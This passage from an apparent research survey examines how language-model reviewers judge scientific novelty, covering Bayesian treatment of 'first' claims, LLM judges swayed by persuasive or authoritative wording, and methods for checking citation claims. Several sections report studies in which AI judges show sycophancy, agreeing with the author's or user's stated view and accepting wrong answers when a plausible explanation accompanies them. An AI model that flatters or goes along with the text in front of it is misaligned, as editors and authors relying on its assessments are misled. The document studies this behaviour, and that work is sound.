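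### How much should a claim to be first count?

It is sometimes reasonable to give a novelty claim some credit. How much it deserves depends on how often authors make such a claim when it is true compared with when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact amount.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 papers are new. The word "first" appears in 60% of the new papers, which is 24 papers, and in 40% of the other 60, which is also 24. So 48 papers make the claim, and half of them are new:

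P(new | claim) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.48 = 50%

The claim should raise a judge's estimate from 40% to 50%.

A judge who thinks that authors rarely overclaim might assume that only 10% of the papers that aren't new say "first". This judge expects 6 false claims instead of 24, and so puts the probability that a paper saying "first" is new at 24 / (24 + 6) = 80%. The arithmetic is correct, but the mistaken belief about authors makes the judge overrate papers that say "first" and underrate those that don't. The correct probability that a paper making no such claim is new is 31% (16 out of 52), but the judge puts it at 23% (16 out of 70).

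If every author starts writing "first", perhaps because a writing assistant suggests it, the claim no longer distinguishes new papers from the rest. The right estimate for any paper is then 40% again, but a judge who hasn't noticed the change will still estimate 80%, now for every paper.

A language model could easily end up in this position. It learns any link between wording and quality from papers written before its training ended, and that link stays fixed while authors change how they write.

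### The model may agree with the text in front of it

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The term doesn't quite fit peer review, because the user is an editor or a conference rather than the author. But most of what the model reads is the author's text, which argues for one conclusion throughout. If models tend to go along with such a text, supporting arguments should make them more likely to accept good and bad work alike, even when the arguments aren't especially forceful.

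Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The same answer sometimes came with an explanation supporting it. The table gives the average share of answers the models rejected.

| Explanation given with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
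|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations generally made the models accept more answers, both right and wrong. Cai and colleagues distinguished a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability) from the amount of support it needs before it accepts an answer (the criterion). On average, explanations lowered the criterion and left discriminability about the same. Generic filler text made the models slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter, so the text had to support the particular answer to make them more lenient. However, two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

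Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques and found that the more rhetorical ones were no more effective than the others, which is hard to explain if models simply treat confidence as merit. It is also hard to explain a penalty for hedging as mere agreement, since adding "I'm not entirely sure" changes neither the answer nor the support for it. Fein and colleagues also found that their simple correction worked for hedging but not for sycophancy. Models probably have two separate tendencies, one to favor confident wording and another to agree with the user.

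A tendency to agree with the text and a penalty for hedging could both affect how a model reviews a paper. Agreement would raise its opinion of any well-argued manuscript, and the penalty would put the cautious version below the bold one. Agreement might also widen that gap, because a model that agrees with a cautious text accepts a weaker claim. The rewriting experiments can't separate the two effects.

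Models also favor agreement with the user when they judge other models' answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three leading models of the time preferred the answer that agreed with the user's stated opinion about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

Some of a model's sycophancy may come from learning to continue a text in keeping with what came before, which all language models do. Researchers have usually blamed training on people's preferences between answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. On questions with two possible answers, the models sided with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time before any training as assistants, 80–92% after training on example instructions and answers, and 92–94% once finished. Across three tests, preference training increased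 sycophancy in only four of nine cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found only a limited pull towards agreement in human preference data, often where agreement was appropriate.

### Authority cues and persuasive phrases

A judge shows authority bias when it gives a statement more credit because of who supports it, regardless of the evidence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that fake references sway both language models and human judges. This matters for novelty because authors usually cite an earlier paper when they claim their work differs from it. The citation can make the claim look checked, even though it only shows that the earlier paper exists.

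Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured 12 biases, including authority bias, in 18 judges. They took pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, then added a cue, such as an authoritative reference, to the worse answer and weakened or removed any such cue in the better one. The table shows, for five of the judges, how many verdicts changed from correct to wrong.

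| Judge | Authority cues | Assertive wording | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| Prometheus 7B | 62.5% | 68.4% | 45.4% |

The strongest general-purpose models did much better than Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge. Some of their verdicts also changed through ordinary inconsistency. Over all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but 291 from wrong to right. All five models are now old, and newer ones may be more resistant to these biases.

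In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to grade incorrect solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. The models could have found every error by checking the mathematics, without outside information. The paper gives detailed results for four of the models on six sets of problems. Across these 24 cases, a claim that a mathematics expert had validated the solution raised the average grade in 18, and an appeal to the effort behind the solution raised it in 23. The increases were small, typically 2 or 3%, but larger models were not much more resistant, and instructions meant to counter the effect only partly worked.

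### General leniency

A lenient model gives high scores to nearly everything, including papers with little novelty. If leniency also caused the framing effect, strict reviewers should show little of it.

Models that give low scores can still be influenced by wording. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave papers an average of about 3.6 out of 10 and Qwen3 VL gave them about 8, yet both favoured confident wording. Li and colleagues found that stricter instructions lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently weaken the effect.

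Leniency varies between language models, even between versions of the same one. Guo had successive versions of Claude Opus review the same 24 ICLR submissions on the conference's four-point scale, and counted a 3 or 4 as acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, accepted 82%, and Claude Opus 5.5, from September, accepted 12%. Of the human reviews, 31% were favourable. Some current models are very harsh. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave a 1 or a 2 in 34 of 40 reviews of award-winning papers that they didn't recognise.

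The two Claude models accepted very different shares of papers even when Guo told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted. The older model accepted 92% and the newer one 12%. Part of the difference was in their criticisms. When Guo removed the scores from both models' reviews and had each model rate the remaining text, the newer model's reviews led to 35 percentage points fewer acceptances than the older model's, averaged over the two raters. After another model rewrote the criticisms in neutral language, the newer model's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older model's.

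The two models still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 submissions, so leniency mostly raises or lowers a model's scores across all papers. It can explain why a model overrates papers in general, but it does little to explain why a model rates one version of a paper above another when their wording differs.

### Which of these problems would prior work solve?

With the relevant earlier papers to read, the model no longer depends on the authors' account. The papers also fill gaps in its memory, as long as the search finds the right ones. They might make a lenient model stricter by giving it more to criticise, but they would not correct a model that scores too generously whatever it finds.

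Extra information might not remove a model's preference for confidence or its tendency to agree, because it doesn't change how much weight the model gives to wording. The judges in Cai and colleagues' experiment had the image, and those in Hwang and colleagues' had the full solution, but supportive or persuasive text still swayed them. Cai and colleagues also had models work out their own answer before judging the proposed one, but this gave only limited and inconsistent protection.

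The result for Llama-3-70B is more encouraging, as correct answers lost only three percentage points when hedged if the model had the reference answer. Wording may matter very little when the evidence settles the question and the model is capable enough to use it. A comparison with prior work can be just as decisive if an earlier paper plainly contains the same method, since the claim to be first is then false however it is worded.

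A search that finds nothing is less decisive. In the invented example, suppose a search comes up empty for 90% of new papers and 30% of the rest, whether or not the authors claim to be first. For a paper that claims to be first, an empty search should raise the probability of novelty from 50% to 75%. The estimate of the judge who underestimates overclaiming rises from 80% to 92%. The search reduces the judge's error from 30 percentage points to 17, and the remaining 17 points come from giving the claim too much weight.

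Changing that weight probably requires changes to the model or to the text it reads. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports some success with training that penalised sycophancy. After this training, three models' feedback on poems and mathematical solutions depended less on users' stated opinions of the work. The improvement carried over to written arguments, which the training had not included.

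## Do models overrate novelty more than human experts do?

Some models do, but it isn't a general rule. On the same conference papers, one automated reviewer called contributions novel far more often than human reviewers did, and another did so far less often. Model judges have preferred research questions that experts found more obvious, but a model choosing between grant proposals did not favor those that experts rated as more novel. Many of these results suggest that models have trouble telling new work from old. A model with that weakness overrates some papers and underrates others, so its average rating can be higher or lower than the human average.

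### Verdicts on the same papers

Phan and colleagues compared five automated reviewers with human reviewers on 600 papers, 200 each from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. They had a language model pick out the statements about novelty in each review and label each one as novel, somewhat novel, not novel or unclear.

SEA, a model trained on peer reviews, called the work novel in 83% of its statements, compared with 62% for the human reviewers. Phan and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to agree with authors. DeepReview gave the least favourable assessments, with 41% of its statements classed as novel, 21% as not novel and 35% as unclear. It was also the only one of the five systems that searched the literature, but it differs from SEA in other ways, so the search may not explain the difference.

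These percentages are rough, because when researchers checked a sample of the extracted statements, they accepted only 42% as valid novelty claims. Most of the rest weren't judgements of novelty. If extraction errors were more common with one reviewer's style than another's, they could account for part of the gap.

The human figure of 62% can't be taken as the correct answer either. Phan and colleagues also scored how well earlier papers supported each novelty statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. SEA scored highest (0.85), ahead of the human reviewers (0.80) and DeepReview (0.77). But the researchers found the retrieved evidence sufficient for only 17% of the statements, and a verdict of "novel" counted as supported whenever the search found nothing similar. The scores therefore can't show whether SEA was too generous or the human reviewers were too harsh.

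*NovBench* compares models with the human reviewers of 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. Each model read the authors' description of what was new in their paper and wrote positive, neutral and negative comments on it. Two of the better models were studied more closely. GPT-4o wrote about the same share of positive comments as the human reviewers, but fewer negative and more neutral ones. SEA-S wrote far more negative comments than the reviewers and fewer positive ones. Both models sometimes exaggerated a paper's contributions, made strained criticisms and added details that weren't in the text. Asking for all three kinds of comment may have encouraged this.

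SEA-S belongs to the same model family as SEA-E, which Phan and colleagues found so generous. The two experiments differed in the papers, the instructions and how much of each paper the model received. A model family can evidently look lenient in one set-up and harsh in another.

*NovBench* also scores how closely a model's mix of comments matches the human mix, where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose that 60% of the human comments are positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative. A kinder model with 80%, 10% and 10% would score 0.8, and so would a harsher one with 40%, 30% and 30%. GPT-5 scored only 0.48, so its mix was far from the reviewers', but the score doesn't show whether it was too kind or too harsh. When given earlier papers to read, it scored 0.65. The conference had accepted most of the papers in the test, so the results offer little evidence about how models treat weak work.

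### Research questions that models like and experts don't

The sharpest disagreement between models and experts comes from RQ-Bench, a test by Sinhahajari and colleagues. They reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Six language models then read the earlier papers that each question built on and proposed five questions of their own. Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

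For 50 of the questions, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. They judged only how non-obvious each question was. The table shows how often each judge preferred the authors' question and how often they preferred GPT-5.5's.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
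| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The two experts agreed on 60% of the questions, and the two model judges agreed on 52%. Agreement between an expert and a model ranged from 22% to 40%, depending on the pair.

The models' preference is less striking than it looks, because the scoring rule gave GPT-5.5 the win if any of its five questions scored higher than the authors' question. A judge that ranked all six questions at random, with no ties, would have given GPT-5.5 the win five times out of six, or 83% of the time, and Gemini did so 82% of the time. The experts considered only one machine-written question, so choosing at random would have given it the win 50% of the time. Expert 1 clearly preferred the authors' questions, while Expert 2's margin of 28 to 19 could easily be due to chance.

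The same problem affects another finding. When the judges scored each question separately, both put GPT-5.5 ahead on non-obviousness in 27% of cases. When they saw all the questions side by side, this rose to 49%. Sinhahajari and colleagues take this as a sign that models break ties in favor of machine-written questions. But GPT-5.5's share of losses stayed at about 14%, and breaking ties at random would also help the side with five entries. RQ-Bench is therefore good evidence that model judges can't identify the questions experts find less obvious, but weaker evidence that they would prefer a typical machine-written question to a human one.

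A preference for machine-written text could also distort such comparisons. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) describes an experiment with eight research projects, each with one proposal by a person and three by AI systems. All four proposals for a project started from the same human idea. AI reviewers scored the AI proposals about a point higher, while human reviewers showed no such preference. This is probably less of a problem in RQ-Bench, where the questions on both sides were machine-written, though not by the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro worded the authors' questions when it reconstructed them from the papers.

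### When models give novelty too little credit

*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found a different error when models judged machine-learning ideas. The models often wrote reasons similar to human ones, but their final verdicts tended towards medium novelty.

A model that favors medium ratings can appear to overrate or underrate novelty, depending on the sample. Suppose experts rate 40 of 100 ideas as low in novelty, 40 as medium and 20 as high, and a model rates all 100 as medium. The model rates 40 ideas higher than the experts did (a positive shift of 40%) and 20 lower, so it appears to overrate novelty. If the experts had rated 20 ideas as low and 40 as high, the same model would appear to underrate novelty.

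The models in that research may have detected more novelty than their verdicts showed. The proposed remedy reads an estimate of novelty from a model's internal activity while it reasons, then gives the model that estimate before it answers. This improved performance by 22.3% over strong alternatives and reduced the tendency towards middling verdicts. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer for their main models.

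Machado (2026) found that a model may also fail to reward novelty when it chooses what to fund. In the experiment, as summarised by Kousha and Thelwall, ChatGPT-4o compared 139 research proposals to the Austrian Science Fund in pairs and chose which proposal in each pair deserved funding. Human decision makers were more likely to fund proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but ChatGPT was not. Machado describes this as a bias against novelty.

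This is consistent with the evidence that models give higher novelty scores for bolder wording. ChatGPT was choosing proposals to fund, and it may have recognised the novel ones but preferred safer projects. It may also have relied on claims of novelty that didn't match the reviewers' ratings. The sample is small, and ChatGPT-4o is an old model.

Kousha and Thelwall also describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which six language models judged the originality of 965 biomedical papers from their titles and abstracts, with five earlier related papers for comparison. One set contrasted Nobel Prize-winning papers with other papers by the same laureates and with random papers. The models could tell levels of originality apart to some extent, but they were too generous overall, even with earlier work for comparison.

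### Better reviews don't settle the question

King and Worthington present the strongest case for AI reviews. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on papers before authors submit them to a journal. The 134 human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. GPT-5.5 compared the human reviews with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8.

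King and Worthington report that GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher than the human one in 87 to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area of reviewing. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors, who compared a sample of pairs without knowing which reviews were AI-written, also preferred the AI review in a large majority of cases. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

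However, these results concern the quality of reviews, and a good review can still be wrong about novelty. rapidPeer asks its reviewers to help authors improve their papers and tells them not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. King and Worthington checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, which can expose a misread table but not an earlier paper with the same result. A judge might reasonably prefer a thorough review with dozens of useful suggestions, even if it accepted a false claim to be first. The experiment also doesn't compare novelty scores, so it can't show whether Claude rated novelty more generously than the human experts did.

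Other comparisons of review quality are less one-sided. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge each comment in a set of reviews. GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer's on 48.6% of papers. That is impressive for an older model, but it doesn't address novelty either.

### How a model can reward the language of novelty and miss novelty itself

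How strongly a reviewer responds to wording is separate from how well it recognises new work. Imagine an automated reviewer that gives every paper 5 points and adds 1 point for bold novelty claims, whatever the paper contains. It reads 50 new papers, 30 of which make bold claims, and 50 papers that aren't new, 20 of which make bold claims.

| Paper | Number of papers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New, bold claims | 30 | 6 |
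| New, plain wording | 20 | 5 |
| Not new, bold claims | 20 | 6 |
| Not new, plain wording | 30 | 5 |

This reviewer has no ability to recognise novelty. It gives the new papers a higher average score than the others, 5.6 against 5.4, only because their authors make bolder claims. It places 20 papers that repeat earlier work above 20 that are new.

A reviewer who judges novelty by bold language will do well only if such language closely follows real novelty. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports a very weak link between the two in 15,328 *Nature Communications* articles. The study measured how much of each introduction promoted the paper's contributions, and used unusual combinations of journals in the reference list as a proxy for novelty. The correlation was 0.052, so promotional language accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation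 in measured novelty. The true link across all submissions may be stronger, because unusual citations are a crude proxy and all the articles had passed review at a selective journal.

The models in *NovBench* also stayed close to the authors' language. On a 1-to-5 measure of how well a comment covers the authors' description of their novelty, GPT-4o scored 3.70 and the human reviewers scored 2.79. The human reviewers scored lower because they relied more on their knowledge of the field and repeated less of the introduction, not because they were worse at judging novelty. GPT-4o's comments covered only 23% of the points about novelty that the human reviewers had raised.

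In RQ-Bench, the experts complained that many of the machine-written questions were narrow and proposed only a small change to one earlier paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate this directly, from 0 for a broad question to 3 for one tied closely to a single source. The human authors' questions averaged 0.47, while GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35, even though the GPT-5.5 average included only the broadest question from each set of five. Gemini could therefore detect the weakness when the instructions mentioned it, but it hadn't counted it against the questions when scoring their novelty.

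Sinhahajari and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each question was to the earlier papers, using programs that turn text into numbers. The authors' questions were more similar to the earlier work than the machine-written ones. A judge that treats unfamiliar phrasing as a sign of novelty can therefore overrate questions that sound new but add little to the literature, and underrate important questions that use familiar terms.

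### Are human reviewers swayed too?

Human reviewers may also respond to promotional language, though the evidence is weak. Yang and Zhang compared the promotional language in *Nature Communications* articles with the published reviews. They split the articles by novelty into three groups of about 3,700. Among the most novel articles, those with more promotional language tended to receive more favorable comments on their novelty. The relationship was not significant in the other two groups.

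Yang and Zhang suggest that promotion helps reviewers notice what is new in papers that really are new. If it had simply fooled the reviewers, it should have helped the less novel papers too. Yang and Zhang also conclude that heavy promotion backfires on less novel papers, but their results don't show this, since the estimates for those papers were slightly positive and not significant.

The scoring method makes even the positive result uncertain. Each sentence about novelty counted as 2 points if it contained a positive word from a list, −1 if it contained a negative one and 1 otherwise, and the score was the total. A reviewer could therefore give a higher score by discussing novelty at greater length, without being more impressed, and a promotional introduction might well prompt such a discussion. The relationship was also weak, as promotion, field, year and number of authors together explained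 only 1.3% of the variation in scores among the most novel papers.

Among moderately novel papers, by contrast, reviewers disagreed more about those with more promotional words, possibly because some reviewers give credit for strong claims while others distrust them. These reactions would cancel out in the average, which would fit the lack of any overall relationship in that group. But the journal had published all the articles, so the reviews that led to rejection are missing.

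Readers seem to respond to bold framing after publication. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, a paper at ICLR 2026, measured the rhetoric of 8,485 submissions to that conference from 2017 to 2025. Language models with different rhetorical personas wrote more than 250,000 alternative versions of the papers' content, and another model judged which text in a pair was rhetorically stronger. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turned these judgments into a scale, on which a text with a strength of 3 should beat a text with a strength of 1 in 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of comparisons.

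Papers with visionary framing later received more citations and media attention, even after the analysis controlled for their peer-review evaluations. This finding concerns what researchers and journalists choose to read and cite, so it doesn't show that the framing swayed the reviewers. Visionary papers may also pursue more ambitious topics, which would attract attention regardless of framing.

The same research found a sharp rise in rhetorical strength after 2023, mostly because authors had started using language models to help them write. If the science hasn't improved as much, a model trained on older papers may now overrate bold claims.

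Human experts can also be too hard on new ideas. Times Higher Education reported on research in which evaluators ranked 150 proposals. Proposals in an evaluator's own specialism dropped by about 30 places on average, and Professor Riedl, who worked on the research, said the penalty for high novelty was similar in size. If experts tend to mark down very novel ideas, a model that rates those ideas higher may be closer to the truth.

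### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison needs a standard that depends on neither the model nor the usual human reviewers. For papers that lack novelty, researchers can choose ones whose main claim is already in a known earlier paper and have specialists confirm the match. Papers that are certainly new are harder to find, because someone may have missed an earlier paper with the same claim. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely on rules of thumb to decide which proposals and papers to treat as novel. The sample should also range from derivative to highly original work, so that a tendency to give middling scores isn't mistaken for leniency.

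For a fair comparison, the model and the experts should have the same manuscript, question, rating scale, and opportunity to search for earlier work. In *NovBench*, human reviewers read whole papers, while the models saw only a few sentences from each introduction. Both should also judge the work at about the same time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) warns that people's standards for research ideas change, so an apparent difference between two experiments may come from a change in the human ratings.

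The model that judges the papers should not have written any of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the proposals in part of Liu and colleagues' experiment, and they mention this as a possible source of bias.

To find out whether bold wording sways models more than human experts, researchers would need to have both groups score bold and cautious versions of the same papers. If the bold versions scored 0.5 points higher than the cautious ones with a model and 0.2 points higher with experts, the model's extra sensitivity to wording would be 0.3 points. The rewriting experiments on ICLR papers don't allow this comparison because only models scored the rewritten versions.

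Getting that figure would take many expert reviews. Each expert should see only one version of a paper, because reading one could influence their score for the other. Human scores also vary a lot. If they had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a simple experiment would need about 880 expert reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. Having different experts review the two versions of each paper would reduce this number by removing the variation between papers.

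## How can a claimed difference be checked against the work it cites?

A reviewer can check a claimed difference by comparing what the authors say about an earlier paper with what that paper contains. Language models are now good at telling whether a passage supports a sentence, at least on test sets built for this task. Finding the right passage in a long paper is harder. Models also often fail to identify the error when authors make an earlier method sound narrower than it is, and this error is particularly important when judging novelty.

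### How software finds citation contexts

A citation context is usually a single sentence. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 83% of contexts fit into one. For *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024), people marked the contexts of 3,063 citations, and a program that took only the sentence with the reference marker found 90% of the sentences they had marked. But the sentences it misses can matter. For example, in "SearchAll [12] looks up every question. This makes it slow and expensive", the criticism is in the second sentence, which has no marker.

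To extract the citation contexts, software finds the reference markers, such as "[12]" or "(Smith, 2020)", matches each one to an entry in the reference list, and looks that entry up in a database of papers. Afzal and colleagues use the program GROBID to extract the contexts and the reference list from a PDF, then match the entries to records in the Semantic Scholar database.

The text around a citation is easier to find with a paper's source files. *EchoReview* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses LaTeX, a typesetting format in which a key links each citation to its entry in the reference list, and extracts the citing sentence and its two neighbours. *OpCitance* (Hsiao and Torvik, 2023) used XML, a format that labels the parts of a document, to extract 137 million citations from 2 million biomedical articles. Referencing styles varied greatly, but it failed to identify only 0.5% of the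 citation contexts.

If a citation links to the wrong paper, the rest of the check is worthless. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper on the mating behaviour of moths that is cited for a statement about organic materials in electronics. A fault in the system that resolves DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers, had led thousands of unrelated studies to cite the moth paper. If a cited paper has nothing to do with the sentence that cites it, a checker should suspect the link before accusing the authors.

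### What citations are for

Researchers began to read citation contexts because citation counts treat every citation alike, even though authors discuss some works at length and mention others in passing. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) continues a review of such research that goes back to the early 1960s. Most of the early studies were small because someone had to read and sort each context by hand. Machine-readable articles later let researchers analyse millions of papers.

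Several schemes sort citations by purpose. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, tested models on two of them. SciCite has three categories, while ACL-ARC has the six below. The examples are invented.

| Purpose | Example |
|---|---|
| Background | "Several systems combine a language model with a search engine [12]." |
| Motivation | "The high cost of SearchAll [12] shows the need for fewer searches." |
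| Use | "We use the search index of SearchAll [12]." |
| Extension | "We add a confidence trigger to SearchAll [12]." |
| Comparison or contrast | "Unlike SearchAll [12], our system searches only when its confidence is low." |
| Future work | "Later versions could adopt the ranking method of SearchAll [12]." |

Sentences that cite earlier work to extend it or contrast with it state a difference directly, and those that cite it as motivation often describe what it lacks. Sentences that cite work the submission uses show which parts its authors did not invent. A background citation gives little information, but it can still point to a paper that anticipates the submission and is only mentioned there in a list, without discussion.

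Researchers fairly often contrast their work with the papers they cite. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the citations in 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025. It classed 19% as contrasting, 21% as supporting and 60% as neutral mentions. They then removed the citing sentences and had six models write replacements, of which only 11–17% were contrasting. If researchers let a model draft their discussion of earlier work, a checker may find fewer stated differences to test. The experiment probably exaggerates the drop, because the models saw only the title, the section heading and the neighbouring sentences, so they often couldn't tell how the two papers differed.

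Models are only moderately good at sorting citations by purpose. Bezerra and Amancio tested eight open models, all small by current standards, and scored them by macro-F1, an average over categories that combines how many members of each category a model finds with how often its labels are right. The best scores were 0.62 with six purposes and 0.76 with three. Small models trained specifically for the task reached 0.70 and 0.85. A system that kept only sentences labelled as contrast would therefore lose some claimed differences, so it is safer to keep every sentence about the most closely related papers.

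### The citing sentence is a claim

Tahamtan and Bornmann describe two traditional theories of citation. One holds that authors cite to give credit, the other that they cite to persuade readers of their own claims. A sentence contrasting a new paper with an earlier one can do both. It credits the earlier paper, but the citing authors choose which limitation to mention and how to word it. The sentence is therefore a claim to be tested and can't count as proof of the difference. According to one study in Tahamtan and Bornmann's review, hedges are more frequent in citation contexts than in the rest of a paper. If a model reads only these sentences, its input therefore contains more of the wording that affects its scores.

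Citing sentences are also often wrong. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 citations with their sources. It estimates that 16.9% of citations misrepresented the source and that 8.0% did so seriously. A minor error might be "42 patients" where the source reports 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A major one might be a firm statement about a disease that the source never mentions. The error rate has not improved since this research began in the 1980s, and it varies so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

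Part of this variation comes from what researchers count as an error. Sarol and colleagues found errors in 39% of citations to 100 highly cited biomedical articles. For a third of these errors, it was unclear what the authors were citing the article for, often because they cited several works together. Excluding these cases, the rate is about 26%. Chen and colleagues cite research that found that about 19% of 3,347 citing claims in psychology left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the source.

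None of these rates is specific to sentences where authors contrast their work with someone else's. Such sentences could be wrong more often, because authors gain from making the earlier work look limited. But authors probably know their closest competitors well, and Chen and colleagues found that papers describe recent work in their own field more faithfully than older or more distant work.

### The comparison step of Afzal and colleagues

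Afzal and colleagues, who presented their system at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, use citation contexts in this way. After a search stage has selected 20 related papers, GPT-4.1 reads the title, abstract and introduction of each. It lists the paper's methods, problems, datasets, results, ways of evaluating and novelty claims. The comparison step then gives GPT-4.1 three inputs:

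- an overview of the research area, which groups the related papers by method and problem and traces how the ideas developed
- the contributions that the submission claims
- the citation contexts in which the submission discusses the related papers

The prompt instructs the model to "distinguish between author-claimed differences and independently observed differences". For each contribution, the model must find the most similar earlier work, check whether the claimed difference exists, and classify it as substantial or superficial. It also considers whether better results might come from implementation details rather than a new idea. The model outputs observations without a final judgement, and a further step condenses them into five sentences for the reviewer.

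Afzal and colleagues based the prompt on four habits that they found in human reviews of ICLR submissions:

- Reviewers checked the relation to earlier work themselves, so the model has to verify the authors' descriptions.
- Some reviewers judged a paper as a whole and others took each contribution separately, so the model examines the contributions one at a time.
- Some looked at the method and others at the complete system, and they expected different things of young and mature fields. The prompt has separate sections for these perspectives.
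- Reviewers looked for missing comparisons and distinguished better implementations from new concepts, so the model has to do both.

Covering all of these angles makes sense because reviewers who disagree about novelty are often discussing different things. Afzal and colleagues examined 45 papers on which reviewers disagreed, and in 34 of them the reviewers had focused on different aspects of the work. In one case, half the reviewers considered the method while the others considered the new application.

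Of the 352 reviews behind the prompt, 234 were negative about novelty, 73 were mixed and 45 were positive. The prompt reflects this imbalance, with repeated instructions to look for places where authors overstate their novelty but none to look for places where they understate it. This could help correct a lenient model, but it might make a strict one find exaggeration where there is none.

Afzal and colleagues read ten outputs of the system's comparison step and found that it mainly assessed how each paper described the work it cited. The step flagged relevant uncited papers but did not base its main assessment on them. Afzal and colleagues conclude that most identifiable overstatement concerns cited work, but the system's focus on cited work partly explains this result.

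By contrast, human reviewers who dispute a paper's novelty seem to point more often to work it did not cite. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) collected 563 cases in which an ICLR reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. In 353 (63%), the disputed paper had not cited that work. A language model identified the cases, and an audit of a sample found 86% to be correct. Even allowing for some errors, citation contexts could probably have helped with fewer than half of these disputes.

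### A worked example

Suppose a submission presents a method for forecasting traffic on a road network. Mathematically, the network is a graph, a set of points joined by links. The graph is fixed if the links stay the same and changing if roads open and close. The authors compare their method with an earlier one, NodeCast, and make four claims about it. Everything in the table is invented.

| Claimed difference | Citing sentence | Passage in the NodeCast paper | Verdict | Difference that remains |
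|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new method handles changing graphs | "NodeCast handles only fixed graphs." | Section 5: "We also forecast traffic on a network whose roads open and close." | Contradicted | None on this point |
| Only the new method avoids retraining when the graph changes | "NodeCast needs retraining after every change." | Section 5: "A new road needs only a quick update, but a closed road requires retraining." | Overstated | The new method needs no retraining when a road closes |
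| The new method forecasts a whole day | "NodeCast forecasts only one hour ahead." | Section 3: "The output is a forecast for the next hour." The rest of the paper has no longer forecast. | Supported | Forecasts for a day instead of an hour |
| Only the new method works on very large networks | "NodeCast fails on networks with a million roads." | Section 6: "Our largest network has 20,000 roads." | Undecidable | Unknown until someone tries NodeCast on a larger network |

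If the submission claims to be the first method for forecasting traffic on changing graphs, that claim is false. A reviewer comparing it with NodeCast should judge its novelty on the two narrower differences that remain.

The verdicts cover only the submission's claims about NodeCast. Each claimed difference also implies that the new method can do what NodeCast can't, and the reviewer has to check this in the submission. The longer forecast, for example, would be worth little if it were no better than guessing.

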